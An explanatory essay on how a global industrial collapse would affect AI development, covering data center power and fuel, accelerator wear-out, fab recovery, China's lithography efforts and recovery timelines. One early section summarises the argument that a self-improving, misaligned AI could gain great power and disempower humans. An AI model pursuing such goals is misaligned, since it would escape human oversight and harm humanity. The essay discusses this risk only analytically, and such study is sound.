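# How a global industrial collapse would change AI development and its risks

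## What is a global industrial collapse, and why would it matter for AI?

A global industrial collapse is a loss of electricity and manufacturing across most of the world that lasts long enough that companies and governments could not simply restart their supply chains. This has never happened. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk (the risk of events that kill a large share of humanity or ruin living standards worldwide) call it global catastrophic infrastructure loss. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a disruption of infrastructure and industrial production on a continental to global scale. The proposed causes are an extreme solar storm, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a coordinated cyberattack, and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay at home.

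Almost every industry runs on electricity, and so does the work of repairing the grid. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a scenario in which communications, water supply and fuel extraction fail soon after the power does, and then nobody can deliver the replacement parts needed to restore it. Some of those parts are slow to make even in normal times. Large power transformers, many of them custom designs, currently take 12 to 24 months to produce, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023).

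A global industrial collapse would also reduce food production. Moersdorf and colleagues fitted a statistical model to global data on corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. In their projection, yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year after a collapse, while farmers ration their remaining fertilizer, pesticide and fuel. Once those stocks run out, yields are 35% to 48% lower than before the collapse. Europe, the Americas and parts of India, China and Indonesia have the heaviest losses, up to 75% in places, while most African countries lose less. This is a worst-case projection, although the model leaves out improved crop varieties and so probably understates the damage. The effect on AI would be indirect but large, because modern farming allows most people to do work other than growing food, including chip design, and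 because most AI development happens in the regions with the heaviest losses.

The definition excludes catastrophes that block sunlight, such as a nuclear winter or a very large volcanic eruption, which harm crops directly and may leave factories standing. A nuclear war could both block sunlight and disable industry. The definition also excludes human extinction, which Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause directly.

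### Why people think advanced AI is dangerous

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. A program starts with billions of adjustable numbers, processes enormous quantities of text, images and other examples, and changes the numbers slightly whenever its output misses the target. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. But producing them takes thousands of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models) working for weeks or months in a data center. Very few factories, or fabs, can make such chips.

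An AI system gets its aims from training rather than from a specification, so its makers learn what it will do largely by testing it. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. A weak system that is misaligned is usually a nuisance. The serious worry is advanced AI, which can do most human intellectual work or more, and which much of the literature calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Denkenberger and colleagues give the standard argument. A system that could do every task people do could also reprogram itself, and the improved version could do the same, so its abilities might grow very quickly. If its goals then differed from human interests, it would have great power to pursue those goals.

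A separate worry is that people could use obedient AI systems to do harm. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead thought deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a misaligned system, though he called this the most debatable of his comparisons.

The outcome people fear most is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves lists advanced AI, nuclear weapons and synthetic biology among the technologies that arguably threaten one. Extinction may be the less likely form. The philosopher William MacAskill expects humans to survive in most scenarios where AI disempowers them, and he sees AI safety as being about who guides the future. People disagree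 about how likely any of this is. An AI powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe might also be able to prevent one, so never building it would not necessarily make the world safer.

### Three reference cases

How much a collapse matters for AI depends mostly on how far technology regresses and whether it recovers. Three hypothetical cases cover the range. They are not forecasts, and there is no reason to think they are equally likely.

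| | Ten-year setback | Hundred-year setback | Non-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grids return within years | Grids return over generations | Industrial-scale supply never returns |
| Advanced chipmaking | Gone, but survivors can start rebuilding it at once | Gone, along with the industries it stands on | Gone for good |
| Engineers and researchers | Most survive | All dead before AI is possible again | No successors |
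| Records | Most survive | Only what lasts for generations | Perhaps some, with no industry to use them |
| Later effort to build advanced AI | Largely the same people | People with no memory of the earlier effort | None |

Even a ten-year setback, though shorter than the others, would be long for AI. The network design behind today's language models dates from 2017, so the gap would last longer than the current approach has existed. Most of the people who built the existing systems would still be alive, and many of them would know one another. They would have papers and code to return to, but they would lack hardware.

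In a hundred-year setback, technology drops back by a century or more. A century before 2026, there were no transistors or electronic digital computers. Survivors of a collapse might lack the working mines, railways and power stations that people had in 1926, but they would have books and ruins to learn from. By the time anyone could train a large model again, everyone who had done it before would be dead. Their tacit knowledge, the skills they never wrote down, would be lost unless successive generations had passed it on.

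Non-recovery means that people survive but never regain the industry that advanced AI needs. Denkenberger and colleagues mention exhausted fuels and ores, a less stable climate and the permanent loss of technical information as possible reasons. Non-recovery would remove the danger from AI, but it may itself be an existential catastrophe. The formal definition that Beckstead quotes covers both extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to intelligent life from Earth. Beckstead points out that this wording leaves open whether a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people qualifies. There is a strong case that a collapse would qualify if humanity never recovered from it.

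### Does AI work stop, does it return, and is the second attempt safer?

People who say a collapse would end the threat from AI are usually making several claims at once, which depend on different evidence.

Whether AI work stops depends on machines and power. Training a new model, running an old one and thinking about AI with pencil and paper have very different requirements, so they might not all stop at the same time. Whether the work resumes depends mainly on population, fuel, institutions and the long chain of industries needed to make a modern chip. A recovered civilization might then make a second attempt to build advanced AI, the first being the one under way now. The safety of that second attempt would depend on what the rebuilders know, how much they trust one another and whether anything forces them to hurry.

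The separation matters because a collapse could stop all AI work and still either reduce or increase the danger from AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a collapse stops the work completely and there is a 90% chance that it eventually resumes. If the second attempt is exactly as dangerous as the first would have been, the collapse has reduced the danger from AI by only a tenth. If the second attempt is about 11% more dangerous, the collapse has not reduced the danger at all, and if it is more dangerous than that, the collapse has increased it. These figures leave out the harm done by the collapse itself.

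Denkenberger and colleagues consider the possibility that a catastrophe would leave people with worse values, which advanced AI might then lock in. They reply that the loss of industry would leave AGI "significantly delayed", so the bad values could have faded by the time it arrived. The delay is easy to accept, but the claim that the values would fade during it is a separate one about how societies change over generations, and it is much less certain.

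### Averted or postponed?

The current debate is little more than a decade old. Brian Tomasik wrote the essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2013 and revised it until 2017. Beckstead's post, published on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell in August 2015, explained the thinking behind a grantmaking programme. In September 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues compared spending on preparation for lost industry with spending on AI safety. Late in 2025 MacAskill coined the term Sisyphus risk for the extra existential risk from having to face the dangers of building advanced AI again after a setback. Only the 2021 comparison is a journal article. The others are essays and posts, and some of the sharper arguments are in the comments on them.

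Most people who meet the subject have one of two reactions, and both are reasonable.

One argument is that a collapse, terrible as it would be, might avert something worse. If developers are on course to build systems that they cannot control, losing their chips would remove the immediate danger. An undated forum question, *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, imagines engineered diseases bringing down civilization this decade without killing everyone, and asks whether this would have narrowly saved humanity from unaligned AI. Soeren Mindermann put the case more carefully in a comment on the post at GiveWell. He wrote that people who expect social and institutional progress to lag behind AI may even see a civilization-scale catastrophe as the only path to a good outcome, because it would delay AI. In the best case, societies might have a few hundred more years to mature before they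 faced the technology again. He called the underlying assumption debatable and the best case fairly optimistic.

The opposite reaction is that a collapse would only postpone the danger to a worse time. It would destroy the machines, but people could still build them again later, and it would halt work on AI safety along with everything else. The people who resumed building AI might be poorer and more frightened, and might live under harsher governments. Beckstead, who guessed that recovery from a global catastrophe was significantly more likely than not, leaned toward this view. So does the researcher Rose Hadshar, who said in a forum discussion that a big war would probably set AI back but could also worsen the culture in which people later built it.

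The two camps are divided more by their opinions of today's society than by their views about collapse. Tomasik described catastrophes as "essentially a 'roll of the dice'" on the starting conditions from which a society develops. Starting again looks attractive to someone who thinks the present society turned out badly. Tomasik thought that today's world, for all its faults, was unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards, and that a new society could easily turn out a lot worse.

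He also wrote that even if catastrophes turned out to improve the long-run future, people should never support them, because so many others care deeply about preventing the immediate harm. He added that anyone who wants a better future should look for ways to achieve it without violating what those others value.

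## How much AI could keep running after the grids failed?

Training of the largest AI models would probably stop within days, because it takes as much electricity as a city. Running a finished model takes far less, so some AI use could continue for years wherever people had a little power and someone to repair the machines.

In November 2026 the biggest AI data center was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, whose computing hardware could draw about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was second at about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates its data center figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about one in five to be off by a factor of more than 1.4. The figures leave out cooling and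 other overheads, for which Epoch AI usually adds 20% to 40%, so Colossus 2 might need 1,100 to 1,300 MW at full load.

### The first days

When the grid fails, batteries take over within milliseconds, giving the backup generators time to start. Most batteries last only a few minutes and a few last a couple of hours, according to *From Backup to Prime Power* in the trade magazine POWER. Most of the generators burn diesel, and each typically produces 2 to 4 MW, according to Legal 500's *Reliable Power* (2026), so a 1,000 MW site that relied on them would need several hundred.

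Fuel is the tighter limit. On-site tanks usually hold enough for one to three days, according to an informal online comparison, *Diesel vs Gas Generator*. Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* estimates that a 500 MW data center would burn about 1.7 million gallons in 48 hours. Enchanted Rock sells gas generators and has a reason to make diesel look difficult, but its figure implies about 14 kWh per gallon, which is normal for a large diesel engine. The site would need more than 90 deliveries a day from 9,000-gallon tanker trucks. Few would arrive after a global industrial collapse, because refineries and fuel pumps also need electricity.

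Other people would also want the fuel. In January 2026 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told grid operators that more than 35 GW of backup generation was idle nationwide. The blogger kilovar1959 argues in *The Hidden 35 GW* that data centers hold the largest share of it. During a winter storm that month, emergency orders allowed some grid operators to make data centers switch to their own generators as a last resort before cutting off other customers. That shortage was brief and regional. In a collapse, a government with the same powers could go further and send the diesel to hospitals and water pumps. AI training would have a weak claim to it unless officials thought a model could help with the emergency.

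### Could a data center run on its own power plant?

A data center with its own power plant could last longer. A hydroelectric dam is the best candidate because it needs no fuel deliveries. Hoover Dam has a capacity of roughly 2,000 MW, which would be enough for Colossus 2, but the river's flow limits its average output over a year to less than 500 MW. A dam of that size could therefore run less than half of Colossus 2 continuously, and only if its operators could separate it from the failed grid and nobody else claimed the power. Both conditions are doubtful. Most dams are far from the largest data centers, and people living near a working dam would want its electricity.

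Some AI data centers have gas plants nearby. SpaceXAI's turbines for Colossus 2 are just across the state border in Mississippi, and Global Energy Monitor's *Colossus 2 power station 1.0* lists one working unit there of 266 MW, about a fifth of what the data center would need at full load. The company has since installed more, and by June 2026 it had enough generation for about 900 MW of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The older Colossus 1 has about 198 MW of turbines and takes another 300 MW from the grid, according to the data firm Cleanview.

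More data centers are likely to have their own power plants in future. The largest projects announced in 2025 were AI campuses that would build and run off-grid power supplies, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). A survey by Bloom Energy, which sells on-site generators, found that operators expected 27% of data centers to rely entirely on on-site generation by 2030, up from 1% a year earlier. These plants would protect a data center from a local blackout, but in a global collapse they would run only while gas kept arriving by pipeline. That supply would depend on wellheads, processing plants and compressor stations, all of which need parts and workers.

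### Staff, cooling and network links

Even with power, a data center would not run for long without staff. *How data center pros handle a snow day* (Billy Hurley, 2026) describes technicians who slept at a site in North Carolina during a 48-hour storm and inspected it every hour. On one round they found diesel starting to gel in a fuel line and restarted the generator to get the fuel flowing. At a site in Houston, staff sealed a leak from frozen pipes that could have disabled an air conditioner and forced them to shut equipment down. Either of these small problems could have stopped part of a data center within hours if nobody had been there. If a deadly pandemic had caused the collapse, technicians might stay at home while the power was still on.

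Cooling is the most urgent of these needs, since servers that lose it must shut down to avoid damage. The equipment is bulky and specific to the site. Colossus 2 had 121 chillers by September 2025, enough for roughly 200 MW, and has since added large arrays of fans. If some chillers failed, a crew could still run some of the servers.

Training AI models depends less on the internet than using them does. The cables and switches that connect the chips are on site, so a training run could continue without an internet connection if its data were already there. Customers elsewhere and the remote engineers who normally help diagnose faults would lose access.

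### How fast would the chips wear out?

After the first months, most accelerators would be switched off but intact. With no factories making replacements, the world's stock of chips could only shrink. How quickly it shrank would determine whether anyone could resume AI work when power returned.

The best-known failure figures come from training runs, and they are easy to misread. Meta trained Llama 3, a family of language models, on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, 58.7% of them caused by GPU problems. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* converts this to one failure per 50,000 hours of GPU use, or about six years. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at Meta, which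 works out at one per GPU every 3.4 years.

These figures count interruptions, most of which do not destroy a chip. Salpekar and colleagues list causes that include software bugs, maintenance and loose cables as well as faulty memory. Only a minority of GPU failures seem to be permanent, according to a forum comment by the engineer thundergolfer in *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy*. Thundergolfer thinks many failures happen because the chips run so close to their limits, and that restarting the chips fixes these failures. If so, operators could reduce failures by running the chips more slowly.

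The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,220 failures among 19,319 of its older GPUs, or 22%. Many of those failures involved a faulty resistor on the circuit board, so a better design might have lasted longer. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU use and finds that reliability depended heavily on cooling. Dividing the failures in the first study by the years of use in the second gives a loss of about 4% a year. This figure is approximate because the two studies did not cover exactly the same chips.

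IBM's experience was worse. Its AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Those repairs would not be available after a collapse.

If 100,000 accelerators survive the collapse and a fixed share *r* of those still working fails each year, 100,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t* will be left after *t* years. The table shows the results at three loss rates for chips in constant use and two for chips in storage.

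| Assumed loss rate | Basis | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use, 4% a year | Titan's failures | 82,000 | 66,000 | 44,000 |
| In use, 10% a year | Llama 3's GPU problems, as if every one destroyed a chip | 59,000 | 35,000 | 12,000 |
| In use, 2% a month | IBM's lower figure, with no repairs | 30,000 | 9,000 | 800 |
| In storage, 1% a year | Guess | 95,000 | 90,000 | 82,000 |
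| In storage, 3% a year | Guess | 86,000 | 74,000 | 54,000 |

Only the failure counts behind the first three rows are measurements. Titan ran for less than seven years, so all the figures for 10 and 20 years are extrapolations. A fixed rate is also too simple, because Titan's failures clustered around three and a half years of use, and very old chips would probably fail faster as their materials aged. All of these studies followed chips in use, so the storage rates are not based on data. Damp, flooding or theft could easily make actual losses in storage higher.

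The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that GPUs can work under load for far longer than three years. Companies often replace chips after a few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and he says the operators of the Titan supercomputer retired it for this reason. People with no newer chips to buy would keep using the old ones until they broke.

Counting working chips would overestimate how many computers still worked. Accelerators usually sit eight to a server, alongside processors, memory, drives and power supplies that can also fail. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody moved chips between servers, only about 1.5% of servers would still have all eight working after five years. Technicians who could combine good parts from several broken servers would save most of the rest. The number of working servers would therefore depend heavily on whether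 people with those skills were still alive and had a reason to do the work.

### Training a model, running one, and using a laptop

Training the most capable models would be the first AI work to stop. In the usual method, one failed chip stops the tens of thousands of others working with it. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a cluster of 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, so with a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster did useful work only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups and letting the healthy groups continue while one recovered.

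Operators also need spare hardware. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for two and a half years and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more hardware than the work required. After a collapse, survivors could no longer replace the spares they used.

Training at a smaller scale is much less demanding. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a language model with 65 billion parameters on 480 GPUs, with four backup servers. Hardware failed almost every week, and a backup server replaced the faulty one each time. At about 10 kW per server, the cluster would draw around 0.6 MW, which a small hydroelectric plant could supply. In the table's most pessimistic case, 800 of the 100,000 chips still work after 20 years, more than the 480 used for K2. A model trained on them would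 be far behind the best systems of 2026, but AI research could continue.

Running a trained model takes much less hardware again. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 405 GB, which fits in the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. Meta has since trained a model with 2 trillion parameters, which would need four such servers. Those would draw about 40 kW before cooling, which would take a generator some 70 gallons of diesel a day to supply. A commercial service needs far more chips because it has millions of users. A town or a government office with questions about engineering or medicine could manage with a few servers, provided the model's files had survived.

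Small models would last longest. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 GB and runs on many ordinary laptops, which a solar panel can power. Laptops are spread across homes and offices all over the world, so no regional disaster would destroy them all. Small models make more mistakes and know less than large ones, and running them would not produce a more capable system.

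In a ten-year setback, frontier training would stop and the other uses would continue in places. Training might then resume before chipmaking did. If a grid came back after five years and most chips had stayed in dry storage, 86,000 to 95,000 of every 100,000 would be ready to use, by the table's guesses. A company that could find enough of them, along with engineers and a working cooling system, might repeat a 2026 training run on 2026 hardware. Electricity would probably be the main obstacle, since a recovering country would have better uses for a gigawatt.

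A hundred-year setback would outlast all of this equipment. Solder, plastics and capacitors all deteriorate, so the formula's estimate of 37,000 stored chips left after a century, at a loss rate of 1% a year, is not credible. Large models would probably stop running within a few decades and laptops not much later, leaving a long period with no AI. If industry never recovered, the decline would begin the same way. A few communities with small dams or solar panels might keep old computers going for a generation, but there would be no more computers after those failed.

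### Who would hold the surviving computers?

A collapse could affect most of the world but spare some regions, and AI computing is very unevenly spread. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. North America accounted for 80% of the power in the giant projects that companies proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

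If North America kept its power while other continents lost theirs, its existing lead in AI computing would become close to a monopoly. If North America lost power and northern China did not, Horinger could become one of the most powerful working data centers in the world without adding any chips. The African countries that would lose the least food production, and so be best able to feed themselves, have little AI hardware and might have no large AI systems to run.

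Whoever held a near-monopoly on AI would have no close competitor, and so less reason to skip safety tests to finish first. But nobody outside could check what they were doing or build a rival system if they abused their position. Which effect mattered more would depend on who held the monopoly.

The advantage might also be smaller than it sounds. After a collapse, food, fuel and spare parts would be scarce, and AI could help produce them only where people still had farms and workshops in which to use its advice. A government that had only a data center might have to trade computing time for diesel, while one that had kept its factories running would be powerful with or without AI.

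Chips are also easy to move. A server weighs little more than a large person, so a region with power could buy or seize hardware from places without it, and use that hardware for computing and spare parts. This would extend a monopoly but not make it permanent, because half of the chips in use would be gone in about 17 years at the 4% annual loss rate, or about 7 years at the 10% rate. After that, the lead would pass to whoever could make new chips.

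## Would the loss of chipmaking be permanent, or how long would rebuilding take?

The loss of chipmaking would probably be permanent only if people never regained an industrial economy. If most engineers survived, rebuilding might take 5 to 20 years. If technology fell back by a century or more, it would take generations and perhaps centuries. Surviving accelerators would allow some AI training until they wore out.

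### What does an advanced fab need?

An advanced chip begins as quartz, which chemical companies turn into silicon and purify until fewer than one atom in a billion is an impurity. Other companies melt the silicon, draw it out as a single large crystal and saw it into thin discs called wafers, about 30 cm across. In the fab, one machine coats each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, add layers of metal or insulator and clean off the residue. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times with different patterns, which takes about three months and more than a thousand steps. Another factory then cuts up the wafer and mounts each chip beside its memory. Almost all the memory for AI accelerators comes from three companies.

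The hardest machine to replace is the one that prints the finest patterns, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A laser produces the light by turning droplets of tin into plasma. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Until recently only the Dutch company ASML could make these machines, according to Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* (2025). Only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. Each machine has hundreds of thousands of parts, and more than 800 companies contribute to it, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin'den gelişmiş çip üretimi için kritik adım*.

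A fab also needs a constant supply of very pure water, gases and acids, and air that is filtered day and night, because tiny amounts of dirt ruin chips. A large fab can draw more than 100 MW of electricity, which has to be steady because a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can stop the machines. Thousands of technicians keep the equipment adjusted, and many of them work for the companies that built it.

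A supplier with no competitor can delay the whole industry's recovery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chipmaking needs 50 irreplaceable suppliers, and each has a 95% chance of working again within five years of a collapse. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 50 are working is 0.95^50, or about 8%. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because engineers could find substitutes for many products. But chipmaking could still be impossible after almost every supplier has recovered.

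Chipmaking partly depends on existing chips, because lithography machines contain them, as do the control systems of chemical plants and power stations. Survivors could take ordinary chips from old cars and appliances for many years, so this dependence would slow a restart without preventing it.

### How quickly have fabs recovered from real interruptions?

Power cuts and earthquakes have stopped fabs many times. The companies themselves reported the figures in this table.

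| Fab | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renesas, Naka, Japan, March 2011 | Earthquake | Nearly three months before production restarted |
| Toshiba Memory and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | Power cut of 13 minutes | About a month to return to normal; Western Digital lost roughly 6 exabytes of memory chips |
| Samsung, Austin, Texas, February 2021 | Loss of power in a winter storm | More than a month to return to normal; about 71,000 wafers affected |
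| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake | More than 70% of machines recovered within 10 hours; losses of about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million) |

At Yokkaichi, a 13-minute power cut caused weeks of disruption. When the power fails, wafers partway through a step are often ruined, and technicians have to clean, test and readjust the machines before using them again. TSMC recovered much faster because its buildings and procedures are designed for earthquakes and its most important machines were undamaged.

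All four fabs recovered while industry elsewhere was still working. At Naka, carmakers and other customers sent up to 2,500 people a day to help with repairs. After a global industrial collapse, a fab's customers and suppliers would be struggling too.

Shortages of materials have been less harmful so far. In March 2022 the Russian invasion halted production at two Ukrainian companies that together made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of many lithography machines. Chipmakers kept producing by using their stocks and buying neon from other countries. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene closed the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz used in crucibles for growing silicon crystals. Mining resumed within a few weeks. Stocks covered the gap in both cases but would not last through years without deliveries.

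No company seems to have restarted an advanced fab after years without power. Over time, damp would corrode the machines, leftover chemicals would damage pipes and valves, and dust would settle in the cleanrooms. Engineers might save many of the machines if they had time to drain and seal them before leaving. After a sudden collapse, they might have to use most of the machines for spare parts.

### How long did it take the first time?

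Researchers at Bell Labs built the first transistor in December 1947. Intel sold its first microprocessor, with about 2,300 transistors, in 1971. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, released in 2022, has 80 billion. It took 79 years to get from the first transistor to the accelerators of 2026.

With good records, people could repeat this work in less than 79 years. Much of the original time was spent finding out what was possible and waiting for enough demand for chips to pay for the next generation of factories. Rebuilders would know that the finished product worked and could skip the designs that failed.

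EUV lithography is a better guide to how long the slowest part would take. Japanese researchers projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. ASML shipped its first prototype machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV in about 2019. It therefore took about 13 years to get from a prototype to a technology reliable enough for a factory, even with customers funding the work and every supplier in business.

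### How fast is China catching up?

China is the best current test of how quickly people can reproduce this technology, because ASML has never been allowed to sell it an EUV machine. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country, according to an account of Reuters reporting in Asia Times. They completed a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip when Reuters described it in December 2025. The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had earlier said that China would need "many, many years", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

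More recent reports suggest that 2030 may be optimistic. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex displayed a light source, one component of an EUV machine, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. Langdao Silex claims an output of 15 W, while ASML introduced 250 W sources in 2018 and 2019. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, the true gap may be wider, because Langdao Silex appears to measure its light at the plasma, while ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026 to improve its own light source. Its founder says the prototype is good enough for inspecting chips, but according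 to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a full lithography machine is still far off.

China has got further with an older method that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the pattern by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own. This took more than two decades, since China has had a company devoted to lithography machines since 2002. Relying on the machines in a factory is harder than making them. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that China had announced a DUV machine several years earlier and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

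Survivors of a collapse would have a harder task than China in most ways. China has reliable electricity, a huge electronics industry and plenty of money, and its engineers can take parts from older ASML machines or buy them through middlemen. In a ten-year setback, though, survivors would have a large advantage, because many of the people who designed and built the existing machines would still be alive, their drawings would still exist, and nobody would be trying to keep the technology from the survivors.

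### Would older chips be enough?

Rebuilders might not need EUV. Nvidia made its A100 accelerator, released in 2020, with a process that used only DUV light. Meta trained Llama 2, its leading language model of 2023, on A100s. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, on an older chip, the V100.

A rough calculation shows how many more chips a training run would need if the chips were older. Suppose the run needs 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, about what Epoch AI estimated for the largest models of 2025. Suppose it lasts a year and the chips achieve 40% of their advertised speed. The number of chips needed is then 5 × 10^26 divided by the product of the number of seconds in a year and 40% of each chip's advertised speed in operations per second.

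| Chip | Year | Lithography | Chips needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | EUV and DUV | 40,000 | 28 MW |
| A100 | 2020 | DUV only | 127,000 | 51 MW |
| V100 | 2017 | DUV only | 317,000 | 95 MW |
| GTX 580, a graphics card for games | 2010 | DUV only | 25 million | 6,100 MW |

By this measure, a civilization with 2017 chipmaking technology could train a 2025 model using about three times as much electricity. A wafer yields perhaps 30 working chips the size of a V100, so the 317,000 chips needed would take about 10,000 wafers. A small fab could produce that many in a few months, though getting to the first good wafer would be the hard part.

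The chipmaking of 2010 does very poorly in the table, partly because the GTX 580 was designed for games. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, was made with technology only one generation newer and could do 92 trillion simple operations a second, though it could only run models, not train them. A chip designed to train AI would do much better than the GTX 580, even if it were made on the same machines.

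Older chips would be a serious limit if advanced AI needed far more computing than the models of 2025 did. A training run 100 times as large would draw about 9,500 MW on V100s, several times as much as any data center in 2026. Nobody knows how much computing advanced AI requires, so it is unclear whether 2017-level chips would be enough. Rebuilders could at least resume serious AI research with them, without first having to rebuild the most difficult machine.

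### How quickly could a whole civilization recover?

After a deeper collapse, survivors would have to restore farming, mines, power stations and schools before turning to fabs. People would very probably survive to attempt this. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered a catastrophe that killed 90% of the world's population, destroyed much of its infrastructure and severely cooled the climate. She thought extinction was very unlikely to follow, because at least hundreds of thousands of people could live on stored food until they learned to produce their own.

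The time they would need is much less certain. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that it would take about 5,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to modern industry, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500 years. He adds up three stages:

- Settled farming takes about 2,000 years. This is roughly how long it took in the Near East, and it is also the longest recovery in a study of ancient population declines.
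- The growth of large states with writing and government takes about 2,500 years, based on the histories of 23 regions.
- Industrialization takes about 500 years, judging by how the share of workers in farming has fallen since 1500.

These figures describe people doing everything for the first time. Survivors would have books, tools and ruins to copy, and a few generations after a collapse they would still know that electricity and antibiotics were possible. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years by using knowledge and technology from countries that had already industrialized. He doubts survivors could match this pace, because there would be no industrial countries left to help them.

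Rodriguez is more optimistic. In a separate draft, which she published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong, she estimated that survivors would industrialize 3 to 90 times as fast as people did originally. Starting from hunting and gathering, her best guess was that this would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years. The range of 3 to 90 equals the product of her separate factors for resources, knowledge, population and institutions. By far the largest factor is a speed-up of 5 to 10 times from surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, which she called very speculative. Much of her optimism depends on this factor, because without it recovery would be between half as fast and nine times as fast as the original industrialization.

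MacAskill puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left only 8 million. This estimate is his judgement rather than a calculation, and it doesn't cover how long recovery would take.

Rebuilding chipmaking could take a long time just because the population would have to regrow. The modern industry needs many specialists and enough customers to pay for them. If that required 800 million people, which is only a guess, a population of 8 million would have to grow a hundredfold. That would take about 460 years at 1% a year, or 230 years at 2%, which is close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown. A smaller population with good records might manage, but a society of a few million could hardly spare enough people to staff 800 specialist suppliers.

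### Could a lack of fuel and ore prevent recovery?

The main argument against recovery is that people have already dug up much of the easily reached coal and rich ore they used to industrialize. A commenter on Jehn's essay argued that fossil fuels made industrialization possible, so their decline could rule out a return to it. Jehn thinks people would probably get back to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years, but he considers further recovery quite uncertain.

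After a collapse in the near future, a shortage of coal would be less of an obstacle to rebuilding than it might seem. The world still has more than a trillion tonnes of coal that companies could mine profitably, enough for over a century at the current rate, and some of it lies in open pits. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood, though that would compete with farming for land. Existing dams could supply electricity for decades if people maintained them. Dams producing an average of 500 MW on one river could run several large fabs, so chipmaking would not require today's total energy use.

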